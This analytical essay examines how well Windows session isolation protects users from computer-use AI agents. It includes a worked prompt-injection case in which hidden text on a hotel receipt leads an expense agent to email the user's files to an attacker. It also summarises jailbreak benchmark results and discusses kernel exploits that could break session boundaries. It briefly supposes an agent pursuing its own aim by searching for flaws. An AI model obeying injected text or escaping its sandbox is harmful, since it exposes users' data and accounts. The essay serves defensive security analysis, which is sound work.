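Microsoft says an agent can hand control back to a person when needed, so a hostile agent could wait to do this until it has a fake login page ready. A request for the user's own Windows password should make the user suspicious, because the agent's session runs under a different account and has little use for that password. If the view of the session fills the screen with what looks like the Windows sign-in page, pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del exposes a fake.

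Shared control can also cause accidents. *Agent session lifecycle* describes Cloud PC sessions that a person can observe or "co-drive" with the agent. The two share one keyboard focus, so if both type at once, part of an expense total could land in a password field. Pausing the agent's input while the person takes over would prevent this. The service resets each Cloud PC when a session ends, so a login saved there should not remain for the next task, but a local agent account keeps its files and logins until someone removes them.

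### Approval prompts

When an agent needs approval for an important action, the user may see only a prompt and two buttons. How far the user can trust the prompt depends on which component draws it, which session it is drawn in, and where its description of the action comes from.

| Prompt | Where it appears | Source of the description | Could an isolated agent press the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
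| Windows asks whether an agent may use the six folders | User's session | Windows, from the agent's request | No |
| The agent's app asks before a sensitive step | The app's window in the user's session | The app or the model | No, unless the app gives the agent a way to do so |
| A program in the agent's session asks for confirmation | Agent's desktop, which the user sees in the live view | That program, or the agent imitating it | Yes |

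Isolation makes the first two prompts more reliable because an agent in another session cannot cover their text or click "Allow", as it could on the user's own desktop. A prompt on the agent's own desktop lacks this protection, because clicking buttons there is the agent's job.

Describing the agent's actions to the user is harder. For folder access, Windows can identify which agent account made the request and what it requested, so a misled agent cannot disguise either. Windows cannot identify the reason, so its prompt would look the same whether the agent needed the receipts for its task or was following an instruction hidden in one. Windows also cannot describe most of what an agent does on a website. When the agent presses "Pay", Windows registers a mouse click but not the payee or the amount.

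Such prompts have to come from the agent's app. Microsoft says that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive actions, but doesn't specify whether the model or a fixed rule triggers the request. If the model does, a misled agent might skip the request or describe a payment to a stranger as submitting the claim. Security researchers have shown that an approval dialog can describe one action while authorizing another.

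An app can improve on this by taking details, such as the name of the file to delete, from the action it is about to carry out instead of from the model's summary. For a payment, though, the app would have to read the amount from a page in the agent's session, and a hostile agent could have altered that page. A bank that sends the payee and amount to the user's phone for confirmation avoids this problem, because the agent has no part in writing the message.

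### Does sharing undo the separation?

An agent given six folders, a shared clipboard and a login typed in by the user regains much of the access that session isolation removes.

The user and Windows can control what crosses the boundary much more easily than what happens on a shared desktop. There, any program can take a screenshot, and Windows neither asks the user nor keeps a routine record of which program did it. A folder grant has a name and a setting, and it can be turned off. For connectors, Microsoft has built a proxy, a layer that requests pass through, to support consent, auditing and containment. Because the agent has its own account, Microsoft can also attribute what it does in its session to the agent and not to the user. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* reports on planned controls that would let a company stop an agent from changing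 data partway through a task while still letting it read.

Revoking access to Downloads does not retrieve a bank statement the agent has already sent to someone, and a log is useful only if somebody reads it. The reply holds only if the grants are narrow, and write access to six folders is not narrow.

So the third premise, in the form Microsoft's argument needs, is false in the agent workspace preview once the user approves the folders. It is nearly true for an expense agent that has read-only access to one folder of receipts, no shared clipboard, no connectors in the user's session, and a view that passes on no keystrokes. That agent could still show the user a false confirmation page, but it could not read the bank statement or leave a program on the user's desktop. It would also need its own login to the expense system, preferably one that can only submit claims.

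## Hostile content that steers the agent inside its own session

Even an expense agent with read-only access to a single folder has to read the receipts in it, and anyone who can send the user a receipt can put text on it. Session isolation does not filter what the agent reads or control what it does with an online account it is signed in to. The fifth premise of Microsoft's argument is that harm done in these ways matters little compared with UI spoofing, input injection and cross-session leakage.

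### How text on the screen becomes an instruction

The user's request and the contents of the screen both reach the agent's model as input. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) attributes prompt injection to language models' inability to reliably tell a user's instructions from untrusted data. The agent needs some of the instructions on the screen, so telling it to ignore them all would not work. If the expense form says that hotel claims require an invoice number, the agent has to find one.

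An attacker can put hostile text in a web page, a document, an image, a chat message or a paid pop-up advertisement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker does not have to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and may work on any agent that summarises an inbox. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user.

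Microsoft calls the problem cross-prompt injection. On the page that introduces the agent workspace, it warns that "malicious content embedded in UI elements or documents can override agent instructions", which could lead to data theft or malware installation. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature*, the company advises users to turn the feature on only if they understand the security implications. Microsoft therefore does not present the separate session as a solution to injection.

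Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a trusted signature, so that it can block malicious ones. This helps against a fake expense agent, but a hijacked agent is still the publisher's genuine program, and its signature remains valid.

### How a receipt can empty a folder

Suppose the expense agent runs in its own session and account, with read-only access to the folder of receipts. The employer's website confirms each claim by email, so the user has signed the agent's browser in to their mailbox. One receipt, supposedly from a hotel, has a line of small type under the total. It says that the tax office requires copies of all receipts in the folder and gives an address to send them to.

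The agent reads the line along with the total. It opens the mailbox, attaches the folder's contents, sends the message and then files the claim correctly. The user sees an approved claim and has no reason to look further.

The attacker now has the receipts, with the user's name, address and travel dates, even though every component worked as designed. Windows let the agent read the folder because the user had shared it. The agent clicked and typed only in its own browser, and the mail provider accepted the message because the login was valid. The agent showed the user no false window and sent no keystrokes to the user's desktop, and no data passed from the user's session to the agent's.

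The mailbox may be more valuable to an attacker than the folder. An agent signed in to it can search for old bank statements, or ask another website to reset the user's password and open the link that arrives. The messages are on the provider's servers, so the agent can reach them just as easily from any session. An agent could also leak the folder without any attacker, if it attached the folder by mistake or had its own reasons for sending it.

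The fifth premise is therefore false for an agent that holds valuable data or logins. The practical risk depends partly on how often agents follow such instructions.

### Experiments from 2024 and 2025

In an early study, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added pop-ups to two existing collections of computer tasks. They tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks, all chosen because they were easy. When a pop-up was on the screen, the agents clicked it in 86% of their steps on average. Telling them to ignore pop-ups made little difference.

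That figure measures clicks rather than damage, because nothing happened after a click. The standard attack also relied on the attacker knowing the user's request and repeating it in the pop-up. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the rate for one model working from desktop screenshots fell from 93.3% to 53.9%. A false virus warning, which requires no knowledge of the request, still had a rate of 90.0%.

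*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would carry out a whole hostile task. Its 306 test pages imitated Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a chat service and an email service. Some agents could use only a browser, while others could also open files and run commands. Hostile text on a page might tell an agent to find a file with the user's bank details and use it to fill in a form. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had carried out the task.

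When Claude 3.7 Sonnet controlled the computer, it completed the hostile task in 16.7% of cases on the news site and 46.2% in the chat service. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet never completed it on the news site but did so in 51.3% of chat cases. On the imitation Amazon site, the six browser agents, which lacked Anthropic's extra defences, completed it in 73.7% to 100% of cases, compared with 31.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with control of the computer.

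The user's own request strongly affected how often the agent attempted the hostile task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 96.67% of cases when it had to reply to emails, compared with 16.67% when it only had to summarise them. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two tasks, since an instruction to send a message is more plausible when the agent is already writing and sending messages. An expense agent is in a similar position, since its job is to pass documents to other people.

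A person would easily notice most of these attacks, but the researchers assumed that nobody was watching. Session isolation makes that assumption more realistic. On a shared desktop the user might glimpse a strange pop-up, but in the agent's own session they see it only if they open the live view.

*RedTeamCUA* placed its attacks in plain text that a member of the public or a colleague could write, such as forum comments, chat messages and shared documents. Liao and colleagues combined 9 ordinary tasks with 24 hostile goals, worded in four ways, to make 864 tests. They checked the results by running scripts on the affected computer. They criticise OS-Harm, another 2025 benchmark for desktop agents, for using a language model as the judge, because the hostile text could also mislead the judge.

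In most tests, the agent started on the page that contained the hostile text. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs. Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of tests against GPT-4o and 42.9% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its computer-use tools. OpenAI's Operator, an agent with built-in safety checks, had the lowest rate, 7.6%.

Many attacks failed because the agent lacked the skill to carry them out. GPT-4o attempted the hostile goal in 92.5% of tests. On the forum and the file-sharing site, no agent managed to send out a private file, although several often tried. Liao and colleagues then ran newer, more skilled agents from the beginning of 50 tasks on which attacks had worked especially well. Attacks succeeded in 83% of the usable runs with Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the attack in 25 of the 50 tasks and fell for it in the other 25.

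In these experiments, Cao and colleagues ran their computer-use agent in a container, and Liao and colleagues ran theirs in a virtual machine with its own desktop. Both setups protected the researchers' own computers but did not stop the agents from obeying the hostile text or harming the files and accounts they had been given.

### How recent models do

Recent models from the large developers resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's system card reports results on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models in public competitions. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall. The rate was 0.3% for coding and zero for using software tools, but 4.1% for agents that work through the screen. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2%, and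 most others were between 24% and 53%.

Such figures depend on the test as well as the model. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The later Fable 5.1 system card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, lists the same model's rate as 4.8%. Anthropic also leaves out models that the competitions had targeted, because attacks tailored to those models would make the comparison unfair to them.

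Models also resist fixed attacks more easily than attacks that adapt after each failure. In another of Anthropic's tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. It succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1, or 18 when Anthropic switched on filters that look for injected instructions. Against Claude Sonnet 5, it succeeded in 7, or 5 with the filters. The model that does best on one benchmark can therefore do worse on another than a different model from the same company.

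VentureBeat reported February 2026 results for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it works through the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get so many tries at one target, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

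Agents confined to a browser have resisted attacks better. The Decoder reported that none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. This is partly due to the safeguards around the model. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, browser attacks developed against an older model still work on recent ones when the extra safeguards are off.

OpenAI's results show a similar weakness to outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and external content. A receipt is external content. OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, handles harmful requests, such as requests to help with fraud, more safely in agentic settings. That is a different problem,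 because the person filing expenses has not asked for anything harmful.

Independent researchers have found higher rates with purpose-built attacks. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) put hostile text inside images, had the user ask an ordinary question about the image, and adjusted the text after each failure. They got GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to issue a harmful command of their choice at least 47% of the time, compared with at most 18% for earlier methods. This experiment is the closest to the hotel receipt, although it measured the model's output and not a completed theft.

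*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that placed small, specially computed image patches on the screens of open computer-use agents. Across 600 cases, 84.5% of attacks succeeded on the first of three successive measures, but only 20.3% took effect all the way through.

These tests don't establish how often a typical agent obeys a hostile receipt, because they use different models and attackers and count different things as success. But none of the evidence supports treating the risk as zero, and a low rate is less reassuring when attacks are easy to repeat. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time overall. If real attacks worked that often, a hostile email read by ten thousand agents would hijack about ten of them.

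### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The most dependable limits work even when the agent fails to recognise an attack. In the receipt example, the user could give the agent its own mailbox for the employer's confirmations. A hijacked agent could still send the receipts, but it could not search the user's old messages or reset the user's passwords. A submit-only login to the expense system would also keep the agent from changing the bank account for reimbursements.

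If the agent must use one of the user's accounts, it helps to sign it in to that account alone and sign it out when the task is done. Similarly, under one of Microsoft's principles, agents should access sensitive information, such as card details, only in contexts the user has authorised, such as a particular website. But few online services let users grant access that narrowly. A mailbox login, for example, usually covers every message and the right to send new ones.

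Restricting the agent's network connections to the employer's website would have stopped the theft by email. This works less well when the agent needs the mail provider, because a rule that allows connections to the provider does not check who receives the message. Even the expense site may leak data if it has a comments field that an outsider can read. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* describes OpenAI controls that let organisations limit the websites and desktop applications the agent may use, as well as uploads and downloads. Blocking uploads would stop the agent from sending the receipt files, but it could still type out their contents.

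The organisation can also decide when a person must confirm an action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes confirmation prompts before critical actions, together with active monitoring. In *RedTeamCUA*, Operator's attack success rate rose from 7.6% to 30.9% when the researchers let the agent proceed past every check, which suggests that the combination works. But they assumed that a warned user would always stop the attack. In the 50 tasks run from the beginning, the detector for injected instructions stopped 30 attacks, while the requests for permission stopped only 3.

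Confirmation would suit the mail example if the mail program required it before sending to any new address and showed the address from the message itself, because the user knows they never meant to write to a stranger. They are less likely to notice the wrong address if the program requires confirmation for every click, or if the hostile address looks like the employer's.

Detectors can fail when an attacker adapts to them. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences against pop-ups that looked harmless, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. The button's real destination was in the page's code and did not appear on the screen. Their agents used a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which fell for about nine in ten of these pop-ups without any defence. One detector cut successful attacks on the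 screenshot-based agent to 24.3%, but the rate rose to 78.3% when the researchers let the attacker revise the pop-up using the detector's responses. Because the model was small and easily fooled, the figures are a poor guide to the strongest agents, and the comparison between defences is more informative.

The researchers also trained a detector on their own attack pages. It stopped every attack, but it raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups shown to the same agent, up from 1.1% before training. A user whose expense agent stopped for two in five ordinary notices would soon be tempted to turn the detector off. Anthropic filters what enters the model and separately checks the commands the model issues, so an attack has to get past both.

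### What isolation still contributes

A separate session and account reduce what a hijacked agent can reach. In VPI-Bench, 71.6% of the tests required access to the computer itself, for example to find a file of bank details. An agent running under its own account would not find that file unless the user had shared it. Some of the hostile goals in *RedTeamCUA* involved deleting system files or stopping services, which normally requires administrator rights. According to Microsoft, the agent workspace gives agents a standard account, which lacks those rights.

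Isolation can also make recovery easier. Chen and colleagues connected OpenClaw to a public chat channel and posted an image that made the agent overwrite a file of instructions it consults in later tasks. The attacker could then send a follow-up message to make it run code. If an agent keeps such files under its own account, the user can remove the altered instructions by deleting that account. If the agent uses the user's account, someone would have to work out which files it had changed. Deleting the agent's account does not undo changes in shared folders or online, or recall emails the agent has sent.

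The separate account also lets Windows record the agent's actions apart from the user's. Cao and colleagues recommend that operating systems distinguish between the two so that they can apply stricter rules to agents, such as extra verification before deleting files. Microsoft has made this distinction a goal, which it calls non-repudiation, and wants agents to keep logs that Windows can verify against an audit log designed to reveal tampering.

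After the theft of the receipts, such a record could show that the agent's account opened every file in the folder within a few seconds, while the user was working on something else. This would help an investigator find the hostile receipt and rule out the user as the sender.

The mail provider, however, would record the message as the user's because the agent used the user's login, and the recipient would also think the user had sent it. A Windows account identifies the agent only on the computer. If the agent had its own mailbox, the provider's record would identify it too, and the user could close that mailbox without losing their own.

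## Flaws in the session boundary, and virtual machines as the alternative

A separate mailbox and a submit-only login limit what a hijacked agent can do online. On the computer, the user depends on the boundary between the agent's session and their own. Microsoft's fourth premise is that this boundary withstands attacks, including those by the agent itself or someone steering it.

### What two sessions on one machine share

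The agent's session and the user's have separate desktops and clipboards, but both run on the same copy of Windows and share its kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel manages memory and checks whether a program may open a file, a window station or another program's memory. If a flaw lets the agent run its own code inside the kernel, that code can skip these checks and read the bank balance directly from the browser's memory.

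Most drivers run inside the kernel too. Win32k draws the bank's window in one session and the expense form in the other, and both sessions also use the same graphics, file-system and network drivers. These drivers have to accept requests from ordinary programs so that the programs can draw windows and open files. Any of these requests can contain something the driver's developers did not expect.

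System services are background programs, many of which run with high privileges. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) explains that many of them accept calls from low-privilege programs through the Component Object Model (COM), a Windows standard that lets one program use another. A service that does not properly check a request may use its own privileges on the agent's behalf. Many services run under the SYSTEM account, which by default has full control of the user's desktop.

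The sessions also depend on the broker, the Windows component that creates agent accounts, starts their sessions and shares folders with them. It has to take requests from ordinary applications and act on them with high privileges. A mistake in it could give an agent access to the wrong folder or leave an old permission in place. Researchers have also had little time to test the broker, which Microsoft had not yet released when Holmwood studied MXC in June 2026.

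### Flaws that Microsoft has fixed

According to the vulnerability database Vulners, a flaw in how Windows handled session objects let an attacker with an ordinary account hijack another user's session without the victim doing anything. The flaw, publicly identified as CVE-2016-3305, has been patched.

A flaw unrelated to sessions can still defeat the separation. CVE-2025-50168 arose because win32kbase, a part of Win32k, failed to check some of the data that programs sent it. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft Windows win32kbase Type Confusion Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), a program with low privileges could use the flaw to run its own code as SYSTEM. An agent that did so could start a program on the user's desktop, which would make UI spoofing, input injection and screen capture possible again. Microsoft learned of the flaw in May 2025 and had issued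 a fix by the time the advisory appeared in August.

The strictest process container blocks all calls to Win32k, so it should stop an agent from reaching flaws like this one. A separate session leaves Win32k open to attack, because the agent needs Win32k to click and type.

A new feature can also make an old quirk dangerous. One of the nine flaws that Google Project Zero reported in Administrator Protection depended on the way Windows sets up drive letters for each logon. The researcher had known about this behaviour for years but had found no practical use for it. Administrator Protection changed how Windows creates administrators' logons, which let an ordinary program use the quirk to take over a program running under a different account. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but session isolation for agents also creates accounts and logons on demand, so it could expose other old behaviour in the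 same way.

### What Microsoft undertakes to fix

Under its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, Microsoft intends to fix a flaw with a security update if the flaw violates the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough.

| Separation | How the criteria treat it |
|---|---|
| Between logon sessions | Security boundary |
| Between user accounts | Security boundary |
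| Between the kernel and programs without administrator rights | Security boundary |
| Between an AppContainer and the rest of the computer | Security boundary |
| Between Hyper-V virtual machines | Security boundary |
| User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) | Not named, so not a boundary by default |
| User Account Control (UAC) | Extra layer of defence, with no commitment to fix ways around it |

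UAC shows the risk of having no such commitment. Google Project Zero mentions a public tool that lists 81 techniques for bypassing it. Microsoft has fixed some of them, but other silent bypasses still work on the latest version of Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known ones. Many of UAC's weaknesses arise because a person's ordinary programs and administrator programs share one account. The agent workspace avoids that problem by giving the agent its own standard account.

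In October 2025, Microsoft promised that the agent workspace rests on "recognized security boundaries that Microsoft will defend" under these criteria. The promise is consistent with the list of boundaries, which includes both accounts and sessions. If an agent can get from its own session to the user's clipboard, Microsoft has committed to treating that as a vulnerability. It has made no such commitment for an agent on the user's own desktop that types into the bank's page.

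The session and account boundaries, however, cover only unauthorized access, so an agent that reads a bank statement in a folder the user shared crosses neither. Microsoft also reserves the right to decide case by case, and fixes flaws only "where commercially reasonable". The last listed revision of the criteria dates from October 2024, before the agent workspace existed, so they do not name the broker, but a flaw in it would count if it let one account or session reach another. Microsoft's promise applies to the workspace and not to MXC, although on October 6, 2026, Microsoft removed MXC's warning against treating its profiles as security boundaries.

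Even a boundary that Microsoft defends can have flaws, and anyone who finds one can use it until Microsoft repairs it.

### How well AI models find such flaws

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, tested AI agents on 12 parts of the Windows kernel, including Win32k. Each agent had to find flaws in one component, with tools for studying it but without its source code or any hint of where the flaws were. It could run its test programs only as a standard user, the type of account an agent gets in the agent workspace.

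The agents found flaws in all 12 components. Of these flaws, 146 were previously unknown and still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one tested. The study used about $53,500 of model time. Kim and colleagues also listed 228 flaws that Microsoft had fixed since the tested version, and 48 of them were in Win32k.

In the test, a flaw counted if it crashed the kernel. A crash interrupts the user's work, but it does not show the agent the user's bank balance. Turning a crash into control of the computer takes further work and is not always possible. Some of the flaws may also require the user to open a disk image, which the test allowed. The result is therefore better evidence that AI can find flaws in the shared kernel than that it can use them to break into another session.

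Models can also exploit flaws. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. It had also turned off the Windows protections that rely on a hypervisor, so the test provides little evidence of how well virtualization would have resisted the attack.

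A published fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a file to find the flaw. In Elastic's *Patch diff to SYSTEM*, a researcher did this with help from language models and built an exploit that reliably raises an ordinary account to SYSTEM through a flaw in the program that composes the Windows desktop. Computers remain vulnerable to such an attack until they install the update. Microsoft lists updates that install without a restart as part of its security work, and these should shorten that period.

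The danger from these flaws depends on why the agent misbehaves. An agent that makes a mistake, such as misreading a receipt, will almost never break into the kernel as a result. An attacker who steers the agent can find a flaw on their own computer and have the agent download and run a program that exploits it, so the agent doesn't need to be a skilled hacker. A capable agent pursuing its own aim could search for a flaw from inside its session, although it would normally lack the debugging tools that Kim and colleagues supplied.

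### What a virtual machine adds

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, software that uses processor features to divide the computer's memory and processing time among several operating systems. If the expense agent ran in a virtual machine and took over its kernel, it would control only that machine. To reach the user's bank page, it would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor or in the software that connects the virtual machine to the real one.

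The software that runs virtual machines can have flaws too. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026), which describes virtual machines for coding agents on Linux, lists what the user still has to trust, including the physical machine, its firmware, the main operating system's kernel, the hypervisor and the tools that manage it. Mondoo's *Windows Hyper-V Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) records a flaw in Microsoft's hypervisor that let an attacker gain privileges locally, though it does not describe an escape from a virtual machine. Microsoft puts escapes of that kind in its highest severity class for servers.

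A virtual machine also doesn't protect anything the user puts inside it. *Coding Agents in KVM* assumes that an attacker may take over the whole guest (the system inside the virtual machine) and could then steal any login tokens stored there. Shared folders and a shared clipboard carry the same risks as they do between sessions.

The main drawbacks of a virtual machine are memory use, start-up time and access to programs. A separate session uses the copy of Windows that is already running and the programs that an administrator has installed for everyone. A virtual machine has to start its own operating system, keep it in memory, and have its own copy of any program the agent needs.

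### Windows Sandbox, micro-virtual machines and Cloud PCs

Windows Sandbox starts a temporary copy of Windows with its own desktop and deletes the copy when the user closes it. It comes with the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions. It requires at least 4 GB of memory, and Microsoft recommends 8 GB. The user's programs are not available inside the sandbox, so the user would have to reinstall the expense software in each new one.

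MXC's option to use Windows Sandbox is experimental. In the June code that Holmwood studied, the sandbox blocked all network connections except those to the user's own computer, so the expense agent could not have opened the employer's website. MXC also reused one virtual machine across runs, so changes made by one script could affect another. A hostile program that an agent picked up during one task might still have been there during the next.

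Micro-virtual machines use fewer resources because they leave out most of the operating system. MXC supports two, Nanvix and Hyperlight. According to Microsoft's documentation, Nanvix starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 MB of memory. MXC copies files into Nanvix instead of letting it open the user's folders directly, and copies changed files back after the program ends normally. Hyperlight returns to a saved clean state before every run, so nothing carries over between runs.

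Both are experimental, and neither offers the Windows desktop that an agent needs to click through a form. They suit code that the agent writes, such as a script that adds up the receipts. In June 2026, Microsoft cited research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason for adding micro-virtual machines. It recommended them for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside.

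With Windows 365 for Agents, the agent works on a Cloud PC, so it does not run on the same processor as the user's bank page. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents documentation* says these computers are available on demand and each has a managed identity. The service was generally available by June 2026, though Microsoft had not yet connected it to MXC. It is meant for organisations, which have to set up billing and management, and is a poor fit for someone filing expenses on a home computer. The receipts also have to leave the user's machine.

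| Option | Separate kernel | Published cost | Can the agent click through a Windows form? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | No | No second operating system | Yes, if the session has a working desktop | Preview in the agent workspace; offered through MXC |
| Windows Sandbox | Yes | Computer with 4 GB of memory, 8 GB recommended | Yes, after installing the program | Released; experimental in MXC |
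| Micro-virtual machine (Nanvix) | Yes | About 100 ms to start, 100 MB of memory | No | Experimental |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Yes, on another computer | Paid service | Yes | Generally available |

### Qubes OS

Qubes OS is a desktop operating system built around virtual machines. The user might keep one for banking, one for work and one for opening suspicious files. Windows from all the machines appear together on one desktop, so the user does not have to switch between separate views.

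A trusted part of the system draws a coloured border around every window to show which virtual machine it came from. If banking windows have a green border and the agent's windows have a red one, a fake bank login drawn by the agent still has a red border. By default, a virtual machine cannot fill the whole screen without the user's help, so an agent cannot hide the border by covering the display. The user still has to notice the colour, and studies of warning marks on phones give little reason to expect everyone will.

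Each virtual machine has its own clipboard. To move a cost code between machines, the user presses one key combination to send it and another to receive it, so the agent sees only what the user chooses to send.

Qubes therefore shows that people can have both overlapping windows and strong separation, which Close, Karp and Stiegler doubted was practical in 2005. But users have to replace their operating system, and the project recommends 16 GB of memory. Windows has no equivalent marking for an agent's windows.

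### When a separate kernel is worth the cost

People who favour sessions can point out that most harmful acts by a hijacked agent do not require a kernel flaw. In the receipt example, the attacker got everything through a mailbox login, so a virtual machine would have made no difference. A session is also light enough to leave on all day and works with the programs already on the computer. This matters because a barrier does not protect people who find it too much trouble to use. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a micro-virtual machine for coding agents on Macs, reports anecdotally that most people who use coding agents run them without any sandbox.

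The case for a separate kernel is that agents run unreviewed code on a machine whose kernel evidently contains many undiscovered flaws. Microsoft reasons similarly about Windows Server Containers, which share a kernel. It advises customers not to rely on them to separate hostile tenants, and to use containers with their own virtual machines instead. This advice does not mean that sessions are worthless, because Microsoft still treats accounts as a boundary inside a shared-kernel container. But an agent that runs an attacker's program is close to being a hostile tenant on the user's computer.

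Much therefore depends on whether the agent can run its own code. An expense agent that can only click and type in a browser has few ways to attack the kernel, so a session on an up-to-date computer is a reasonable choice. If the same agent can also write and run programs, a line of text in a receipt may be enough to make it run an attacker's code. The fourth premise is then too weak to rely on if the user's session holds something valuable, such as access to a company's accounts.

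A developer could also have the agent fill in the form in its own session but run every program it writes in a micro-virtual machine. An attacker's program would then have to get past a hypervisor, while the agent could still use the desktop. This only works if the agent has no other way to start a program in its session, for instance by downloading one in the browser and opening it.
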